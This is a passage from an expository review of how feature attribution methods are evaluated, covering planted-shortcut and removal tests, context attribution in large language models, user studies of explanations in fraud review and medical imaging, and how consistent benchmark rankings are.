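ERASER, the 2019 benchmark described earlier, established the approach of testing text attributions with both human-marked evidence and removal tests. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) avoided the drawbacks of both by planting made-up words that determine the label, much as Zhou and colleagues did with grammatical articles in beer reviews.

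They used three kinds of shortcut. In the first, a single word determines the label. In the second, that word counts only if another planted word is also present. In the third, the order of two words determines the label. They added such examples to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. These models were at least 99.7% accurate on test examples where the label followed the shortcut. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the planted words must have caused the difference.

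The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top for IMDB film reviews, which average about 200 tokens. For the two-word shortcuts, a score of 0.5 typically means the method found one word and missed the other. Integrated Gradients uses a placeholder token as its baseline, and LIME uses 3,000 samples.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, word order | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, word order |
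|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (vector length) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The gradient is best on BERT but finds only about half of the planted pairs on the LSTM. All four methods find a single planted word on the LSTM, so a test with only that shortcut would not show their differences. Settings matter just as much. On BERT, averaging the gradient's slopes instead of taking the vector's length lowers its single-word score from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative slopes cancel. Switching Integrated Gradients to a zero baseline lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.59.

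The second planted word may not always matter. If a review is already positive and the shortcut also indicates "positive", removing that word might change nothing, and a faithful method could rank it low. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shortcuts that contradict the review's original label, and got very similar results. However, they trained each model only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

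### EvalxNLP and a bias in soft removal tests

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents software that compares eight attribution methods on text classifiers. The software measures faithfulness with removal tests, plausibility by agreement with human annotations, and complexity by how widely an attribution spreads its credit. It comes with datasets on film reviews, hate speech and logical inference. In a case study on film reviews, DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness, SHAP on plausibility and Integrated Gradients on complexity. Low complexity is not evidence of faithfulness, since an attribution that gives all its credit to one random word has the lowest possible complexity.

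EvalxNLP uses soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which randomly mask parts of the input, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores, instead of deleting whole words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that tests of this kind can make a method look more faithful just because its scores let the model see more text. For example, two methods that give three words scores of (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) rank the words identically, but a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score keeps 1.8 words on average for the first method and 0.6 for the second.

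On film reviews, random scores beat DeepLIFT on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.087, because they kept 80 tokens on average and DeepLIFT kept only 20. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. EvalxNLP's ranking on its soft tests may have the same problem if its methods produce scores with different averages.

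With the correction, Huang and Chan compared eight methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. On sufficiency, every method beat random scores on average, but none was clearly best. Most had an advantage only when the test kept more than half of the words. The models may need that much context to do the task, or the methods may rank the most important words incorrectly.

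On comprehensiveness, the results were weaker. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average on both models, but on one of them it averaged only 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random scores. On the other, its lead over the established methods came from a single set of yes-or-no questions, where scores were several times higher than on the other datasets. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM would come fourth, behind plain attention, DeepLIFT and a method that blanks out one token at a time. Papers that introduce a method often rank it first, as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) does on several removal tests, so independent comparisons are more informative.

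### A grammar test with a known answer

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb is "are" because "keys" is plural. They used each method to explain why a model preferred the correct verb form, and counted how often the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens. Their dataset has 29,000 examples from real text.

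Three of the methods divide the model's raw score among the tokens. LRP, the backward method from the image benchmarks, treats the attention weights as fixed. AttnLRP also assigns part of the score to the attention weights and traces that part back to the tokens that produced them. ALTI-Logit splits the score into contributions from each layer and traces the attention part back to the tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
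|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The gradient does well on BERT, as it did with planted words, but is close to chance on Llama. AttnLRP is best on Llama and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ.

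The test assumes that a model uses the subject, but in "these keys are" it could also use "these", and a faithful attribution would then credit that word. This could lower the scores of good methods, but it is unlikely to explain why AttnLRP finds the subject three times as often as the gradient does in the same model.

AttnLRP has a different kind of weakness. It can give different scores for two networks that always produce the same output. When two numbers are multiplied, AttnLRP splits the credit equally between them. You et al. apply this rule to x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network calculates (x₁x₂)x₃, the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it calculates x₁(x₂x₃), they are (12, 6, 6). As with the two decision trees earlier, whether this is a fault depends on whether an explanation should describe the internal steps.

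You et al. also compared AttnLRP with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time, as occlusion does. For BERT on short film reviews, AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was only 0.22, compared with 0.52 for a version of LRP that treats attention weights as fixed. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

AttnLRP may be right despite its low agreement with leave-one-out. On a removal test that compares two orders of removal, like ABPC in M4, AttnLRP scored 6.36 on IMDB, about twice leave-one-out's 3.14. Reviewers often repeat their verdict in long reviews, and leave-one-out gives a low score to any word that another can replace, like "excellent" and "superb" in the earlier example.

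### Tracing an answer to its context

People often want to know which document in a prompt led to an answer. Context attribution scores each part j of the prompt, usually a sentence or a passage. Leave-one-out defines the score as

φⱼ = log p(answer | whole prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without part j)

If removing a passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the passage's leave-one-out score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation. ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes random sets of parts from the context and fits a linear function to the results, much as LIME does. TracLLM combines such scores with a search suited to long prompts, and TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations.

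*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares these four methods on three open models. The table shows the results for the largest, Qwen3-32B. The first two tests use HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The first measures how far the answer's log-probability falls when the top-ranked part of the context is removed, and the second measures how well the scores predict the effect of random removals. The third test uses cybersecurity questions and is based on whether the model's answers are correct. It combines the share of the context's benefit that the top-ranked part supplies alone with the share lost when that part is removed.

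| Method | Top part removed | Random removals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 26.5 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| AttriBoT | 27.0 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 25.8 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| TokenShapley | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

AttriBoT leads on the first test and ContextCite on the second. Trinh and colleagues point out that each test resembles the method that wins it. This resemblance helps a method but doesn't guarantee that it wins, since ContextCite also won the first test on Llama 3 8B, by 41.7 to 23.3. TracLLM does best on correct answers. The part of the context it ranks highest recovers 86% of the benefit of the full context on its own, but removing that part loses only 25% of the benefit, because other parts can often supply the same information.

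*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) also offers early evidence on AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Leave-one-out and ContextCite each identified a sentence responsible for an agent's action in 81% of cases on the strictest setting. All the scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the test was small.

### Did the answer come from the prompt or from memory?

A model may answer correctly from its training even when the prompt contains the same fact. Trinh and colleagues created this situation by training models further on some of the passages. All four methods then ranked the passages differently. Agreement between the rankings before and after this training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the model no longer needs a passage, a lower score correctly describes the passage's influence. Trinh and colleagues still consider the change a failure,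 because the passages continue to support the answer. The change is a problem mainly for users who take a low score to mean that a passage is irrelevant.

They also adapted the methods to label each passage as learned in training or new. No method was right more than 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the labels record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it for a particular answer.

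Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this more directly. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages in a prompt and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value must have used the passages, while one that gave the original value had relied on memory. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the answers from memory still cited a passage.

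The researchers then tested how well ten methods separated the two kinds of answer, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67. ContextCite, which they tried only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. The best method compared the model's predictions at the exact position of the disputed date with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

Neither leave-one-out nor ContextCite was designed for this task. Leave-one-out again gives little credit to a passage if others contain the same date. The best approach is also limited, because it detects what the model knows instead of what it used. In 220 cases, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original date without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

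The labels also depend on how far the planted date is from the true one. For the same model, 4.6% of answers counted as memory when the date was off by two to five years, and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. In some of the latter cases, the model may have read the passage and rejected the date as absurd.

### The cost of long prompts

Leave-one-out needs one model run for each part of the prompt. A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 100,000 runs if each part is a single token, or 200 if each part is a passage of 500 tokens. ContextCite used 64 or 128 runs in the tests described here. AttnLRP instead needs one backward pass for each output token, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes, so the number of passes depends on the length of the answer.

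Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs for leave-one-out need not grow with the prompt. To estimate every score with an error of about ε, their algorithm needs a number of runs proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

Halving the error therefore slightly more than doubles the number of runs. The proof assumes that the joint effects of tokens shrink fast enough as more tokens are involved. Each run also takes more compute than an ordinary one, and the algorithm needs access to the model's internals. Liaw and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-1B, so its value for large models and very long prompts is still unproven.

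A faster option is to predict leave-one-out scores from attention weights. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) trains a small predictor to do this for classifiers built from language models. The predictor added 2 to 7% to the running time, while leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long and ContextCite 68 to 88 times.

The predictor also matched human-marked evidence better than leave-one-out did, although it had learned only from leave-one-out scores. This is a gain in plausibility, since an imitation of leave-one-out cannot measure the effect of removing a sentence more accurately than leave-one-out itself. Cheng and colleagues also report that their method finds evidence for the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. That helps readers check the facts, but it could mislead a developer who wants to know why the model failed.

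### Which findings carry over to large models

Researchers have retested some of the conclusions from small classifiers on larger models, but often with a different task or measure.

| Finding on small models | Evidence from larger models |
|---|---|
| The best method depends on the model | confirmed by the grammar test |
| The gradient's length finds the important words in BERT | close to chance in the grammar test on Llama 3.2 |
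| Attention is close to random scores when top-ranked words are removed | similar on average in Huang and Chan's test |
| Removal tests favour methods that resemble them | partly confirmed by Trinh and colleagues |
| Shortcuts with two words are harder to find than those with one | not retested in these comparisons |
| Results depend on the baseline of Integrated Gradients and the samples of LIME | not retested in these comparisons |

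The planted-word test would be worth repeating on large models. In the closest attempt, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to respond to a trigger word, and the scores changed greatly with the strength of the training.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Many of the methods need gradients or exact probabilities, which the companies behind the most capable models generally do not release. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a test that needs only text. The test removes sentences from the prompt, has the model write a new answer, and checks whether that answer still implies the original statement. The measured effects were limited for every method, because a model can often write a plausible answer from memory.

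## Do attributions help people with the tasks they are used for?

In controlled studies, attributions have helped people answer some narrow questions about a model, but they have rarely improved people's decisions. Even a faithful and stable attribution can be unhelpful. Suppose a fraud model gives a payment a high score because the shipping address is new, and the attribution correctly shows this. The analyst can already see that the address is new, and the attribution doesn't help her tell whether the customer has moved or a thief has the card. If the score is wrong, seeing the model's true reasons for it may make her more likely to believe it. She may also mistake a feature's contribution to the score for the rate at which the score changes with that feature, or have no time to read the list of attributions.

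None of this makes the attribution less faithful or stable, so usefulness for a task is another kind of reliability. Researchers measure it by having people do the task with and without the attribution. Both groups must see the model's prediction. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise an earlier study in which a system with SHAP explanations helped five anaesthetists detect the risk of low blood oxygen. The study compared their performance using the system with their unaided judgement, so the predictions alone could have produced the whole benefit.

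### Finding a flaw that nobody suspects

Developers often use attributions to check whether a model relies on a spurious signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained models to have this flaw, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a signal (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To test each model, they added the signal to images it had assigned to other classes. They called a model flawed if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class with the signal, and sound if no signal switched more than 10%.

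An engineer who knows about the signal can look at attributions for images that contain it. The table shows how closely such attributions matched a map that marks only the signal, for models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays. A perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Tag, flawed model | Tag, sound model | Blur, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
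| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The attributions highlighted the tag but not the blur. They also highlighted the tag in sound models, which hardly responded to it. On the dog photographs, the gradient matched the tag better in sound models (0.76) than in flawed ones (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

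An engineer who does not know about the signal may look only at images without it. On such X-rays, the attributions of flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation. This is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so the attributions differed. But an engineer normally has no sound model to compare with, and an attribution map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. The attributions of two sound models trained from different random starting points might also differ this much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown signals, and argues that some may.

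Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw predictions alone or with an explanation from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The table shows the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

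| Shown to participants | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the explanations, only TCAV led people to reject the flawed model, and only when they had been warned. SmoothGrad still had some effect, since its users rated the flawed model one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions did not. The attributions may have made SmoothGrad users hesitate without showing them what was wrong. The theorem on spurious features cannot explain this weak result, because it does not cover SmoothGrad.

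*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, found that attribution maps can mislead people. In a test with 50 participants, the maps correctly showed them which of two concepts mattered more to a model only 52% of the time, when chance was 50%. Participants were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Deciding whether a payment is fraudulent

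In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested attributions on a real task, with three professional fraud analysts reviewing 1,300 payments to an online retailer. Half of the payments were fraudulent, and all had uncertain scores from the fraud model in use there. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score. In the last stage they also saw the top six features according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models.

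Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with the same analysts and 500 payments per condition. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also added two sham explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
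|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

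In the first study, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. All three attribution methods seemed to recover part of the lost accuracy, but these gains of 5 to 9 percentage points were not statistically significant. With so few payments, the margin of error is about 9 points. The analysts rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, although they were less accurate with it than with the other two methods.

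In the second study, the score made the analysts more accurate, but adding attributions did not improve their accuracy further. The attributions slowed the analysts by 6 to 16 seconds per payment, and random features did about as well as real attributions. Even so, the analysts said they were sure of their decision in 27% to 36% of cases with real attributions, compared with 24% with the score alone.

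Accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated lost revenue, counting a loss of three times the payment's value for each missed fraud and 0.8 times for each blocked legitimate payment. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss, though no attribution method differed significantly from the score alone on either measure. Both studies used the same three analysts, who went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences in speed.

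### Simulating the user before running a study

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers can usually test only a few methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, first check whether an attribution contains the information that the task requires. They train a second model, the agent, on what a participant would see and the correct answers, and test it on new questions. People are unlikely to do well if the agent does badly, but they may also miss information that the agent finds.

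Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on two tasks, recruiting 20 online participants per condition. Participants judged whether raising a certain feature would raise the model's output in one task, and whether the model's training data contained a fault in the other. The fault replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38. Participants saw plots that combined the attributions for 1,000 cases. The study included LIME, SHAP and a generalised additive model (GAM), which is a sum of one-feature curves and so supplies its own scores.

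| Shown | Raising a feature, agent | Raising a feature, people | Data fault, agent | Data fault, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No attribution | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME helped most with the first task and SHAP with the second, so neither is more useful in general. The first task requires slopes, which LIME estimates. People who saw SHAP scores instead were right less than half the time, possibly because they mistook contributions for slopes. For the data fault, the agent's accuracy with SHAP rose from 63% with one case to 84% with ten and almost 100% with a hundred.

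The agents correctly identified the methods that helped people, but small differences between agents did not carry over to people. On the first task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no attribution, whereas people did best with no attribution and worst with SHAP.

### Larger studies from 2026

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared decisions people made without an explanation to decisions they made with one of eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in missing features. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions on credit, income, health and fraud cases. No version significantly changed accuracy. The odds of a correct decision with SHAP were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation.

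These estimates are imprecise. For the version with the best result, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with this version could be anywhere from 66% to 80%.

Three versions, including conditional SHAP, raised the odds of higher confidence by about 50%. One version left confidence practically unchanged, although according to the paper's summary explanations consistently raised it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias (trusting a system too much). Higher confidence with the same accuracy is a reason for concern, but to demonstrate this bias they would have to show that people followed wrong scores more often.

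In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how correct the explanation was. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would label a curve. The label depended on whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, which was hard to find among similar bumps. One group saw a heat map that marked this stretch correctly. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the map so that it covered only part of the stretch.

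| Overlap with the correct stretch | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Faithfulness therefore matters to users, at least when the differences are large. The gap between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. Even with perfect maps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. In the group with the worst maps, 37% still said they understood how the AI worked. There was no group without a map, so the study cannot show whether a bad map is worse than none.

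Such experiments may overstate how well ordinary users handle explanations, because they often exclude people who do not understand them. *CoAX* (2026), for example, excluded 165 people who failed a simple comprehension check, leaving 335 participants in a prediction task that compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation.

### Do automatic scores predict human performance?

User studies are rare, so it matters whether automatic scores can replace them. General-purpose scores have mostly failed to predict how well people perform. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had people classify photographs with an AI's help and found that automatic scores for attribution maps correlated poorly with the accuracy of the human-AI team. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, teams with attribution maps did worse than the AI alone. Baer and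 colleagues describe a later study in which Colin and colleagues had people predict a model's output from attribution maps. That study found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's accuracy, and for some datasets the correlation was negative.

These studies are not conclusive, because the methods' maps also looked different, and their automatic scores often differed little. People may also have recognised the objects without using the maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on attribution maps, reports that Colin and colleagues also tested maps unrelated to the AI. People predicted the AI's output less accurately with these maps than with no map, and real maps were more helpful. The review also found that other kinds of explanation usually helped people more than attribution maps.

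Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether automatic scores predicted how clear people found an attribution and how confident they felt. Scores for faithfulness, stability and brevity showed no positive link with either. For example, SHAP with a baseline of zero did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the least clear. The researchers did not test whether the scores predicted accuracy, but there was little difference to predict because no version changed accuracy significantly.

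The two successes are the experiment by Baer and colleagues, in which large differences in correctness affected people's predictions, and the study by Chen and colleagues, which used simulated users. Both measured the information the task required, whereas a deletion test gives the same result whether the user wants to catch fraud or find an error in the data.

### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

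Defenders of attributions can reply that an attribution is useful even if it only suggests a hypothesis, such as that the model relies on the tag. The engineer can then test the hypothesis directly by adding the tag to other images and checking whether the predictions change. If the hypothesis is wrong, the engineer has only run the model a few extra times. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to sort their models into flawed and sound ones.

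A missed signal is a bigger problem, because nobody will test for it. The engineer can only notice a tag if she inspects an image that contains one. If 1% of images have a tag, a random sample of 50 has about a 61% chance of containing none. She could miss a blurred background even in an image that has one. Adebayo and colleagues mention a well-known success, in which LIME showed that a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but they note that researchers in such demonstrations often already knew of the signal or suspected it.

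The evidence closest to this use of attributions comes from an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, as described by Chen and colleagues. Eleven people explored a model with SHAP and GAM plots and suggested possible faults in its data. Four mentioned the missing ages and three mentioned redundant features. This suggests that attributions can lead some people to a real fault, but the study had no comparison group without attributions. In the larger experiment by Chen and colleagues, SHAP clearly helped people find the missing ages, but they had first practised on examples with feedback, so they already knew what kind of fault to look for.

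This defence applies only to people who have the time and access to run the model. A fraud analyst has about a minute per payment, and a loan applicant who receives an attribution with her rejection usually has no access to the model.

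## How should a benchmark be built so that its ranking can be trusted?

A benchmark's ranking can be trusted if it answers the user's question and would stay much the same with other images, another network or slightly different settings. Published rankings often fail the second condition. In one experiment, filling deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which method came first.

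### How far images agree on a ranking

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a technique that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods, and measured the agreement between examiners with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings are random, and negative if the rankings disagree more than they would by chance.

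Suppose three images rank methods A, B and C. The first two images agree, and the table shows two possible rankings for the third.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3, mild disagreement | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 3, strong disagreement | 3 | 2 | 1 |

We can measure disagreement by the squared difference between two ranks. In the mild case, A always ranks first, so its disagreement is 0. B has ranks of 2, 2 and 3, so the squared differences between pairs of images are 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3. C's average is also 2/3. Dₒ is the average over the three methods, or 4/9. Dₑ is the average squared difference between all pairs of the nine ranks, regardless of method, or 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.444/1.5, or 0.70. In the strong case, Dₒ rises to 16/9 and alpha falls to −0.19, even though two of the three images give the same ranking. With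 many images and no ties, alpha calculated this way equals the average rank correlation between two images.

Tomsett and colleagues used four attribution methods (the gradient, gradient × input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP) to explain one network's predictions for 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. For comparison, they included an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. They scored all five with deletion tests and a test that alters one pixel at a time. The highest alpha was 0.48, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. Leaving out the edge detector, which the tests ranked more consistently than the attribution methods, lowered the highest alpha to 0.37. The lowest was 0.04.

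The average over a dataset can be reliable even when alpha is low. If the rankings from two images correlate at 0.1 on average, a standard formula from psychological testing implies that averages over two separate sets of 100 images would correlate at about 0.92. A benchmark can then show which method does better on average for that network and dataset, but not which attribution to trust for a particular image, which is what a doctor looking at one X-ray needs to know.

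The average rankings also depended on the test. When the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first, gradient × input did best with the average colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were deleted first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input did worst. Since an edge detector can do best on this test, the test does not measure faithfulness alone. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first favours methods that give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, since painting over such areas removes little information.

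### Testing the tests

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) propose that a good test should give nearly the same results after noise too slight to change the prediction, and clearly different results after a disruption that does change it. Their software, MetaQuantus, checks a test by applying both kinds of change to the images and to the network's weights, then combines the results into a score from 0 to 1.

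None of the ten tests examined was perfect. On ImageNet, a deletion test called pixel flipping scored 0.70 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.48. After slight noise, a method's rank stayed the same in about 71% of cases under pixel flipping, but in only 33% to 34% under faithfulness correlation. The experiment compared three methods, so shuffling them at random would leave a third of the ranks unchanged. For a single image, the ranking from faithfulness correlation was therefore no more stable than chance.

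The disruption check is less convincing. If researchers scramble a network's weights, the gradient still gives the exact slope of the scrambled network. A valid faithfulness test could therefore give the gradient the same score as before, but MetaQuantus would count this against the test.

A test can also be very stable and still measure the wrong thing, as Hedström and colleagues warn. One test of complexity kept every rank unchanged under noise, but it considers only how widely an attribution spreads its credit.

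### Other networks and other datasets

In their 2024 paper *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under 26 conditions, which combined four image datasets, six convolutional networks and two orders of deletion.

The rankings often changed with the conditions. The table shows how many pairs of rankings had a correlation above 0.8, which the researchers call strong.

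| What changed | Pairs with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of deletion | 0 of 9 |

The threshold of 0.8 is strict, since moving one method from first place to last lowers the correlation between two otherwise identical rankings of eight methods to 0.33. But such moves did occur. Guided backpropagation was among the better methods for one network design trained on ImageNet, and third from last for the same design trained on photographs of food.

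Rankings also hardly changed between stages of the same training run, so testing several saved versions of one network is no substitute for testing different networks.

Finally, ROAD, which fills in missing pixels less noticeably, did not produce a strong correlation between any two of the four conditions tested. ROAD was designed to make the two orders of deletion agree for the same network. Only two of the six pairs of conditions test that. The other four differ in both network and dataset, which makes this a harder test than ROAD's developers had in mind.

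The ranking of two methods can also reverse from one dataset to another. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it is based on, which needs less computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better for 60% to 80% of images on most tests. On MNIST digits, DeepLIFT did better for most images on almost every test.

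Gevaert and colleagues confirmed on eight datasets that different tests usually have low correlations with one another. Correlations were higher between versions of the same test that masked pixels in different ways, ranging from 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet. However, these correlations compare one method's scores across images. They show whether the method scores well on the same images in both tests, and two tests could agree on this while ranking the methods in opposite orders. Gevaert and colleagues also suggest running only one order of deletion to save time, because scores from the two orders are strongly correlated across images. But Duan and colleagues compared the rankings of methods directly, and their results are a good reason to run both.

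### More consistent rankings from a different network

Some of the inconsistency may arise because networks respond erratically to masked images. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) therefore trained networks on masked images as well as ordinary ones. It also tried adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network, and a loss function that discourages overconfidence.

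Training on masked images raised alpha by 0.06 on average across 12 attribution methods, eight tests and five datasets. Combining all three changes raised it by 0.08, but adversarial training alone lowered it by 0.01. The effect varied widely between tests. On photographs of cars, for example, using masked images and the new loss function raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for one test and lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for another.

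This makes a benchmark more consistent by changing the network that the attribution methods explain. On bird photographs, the same combination raised accuracy on masked images from 44% to 58% but lowered it on ordinary images from 77% to 74%. The new network may also use different features. A hospital could train its own model this way and then trust the ranking more, but the ranking may not apply to a model trained in the usual way.

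### Start with the question and the model

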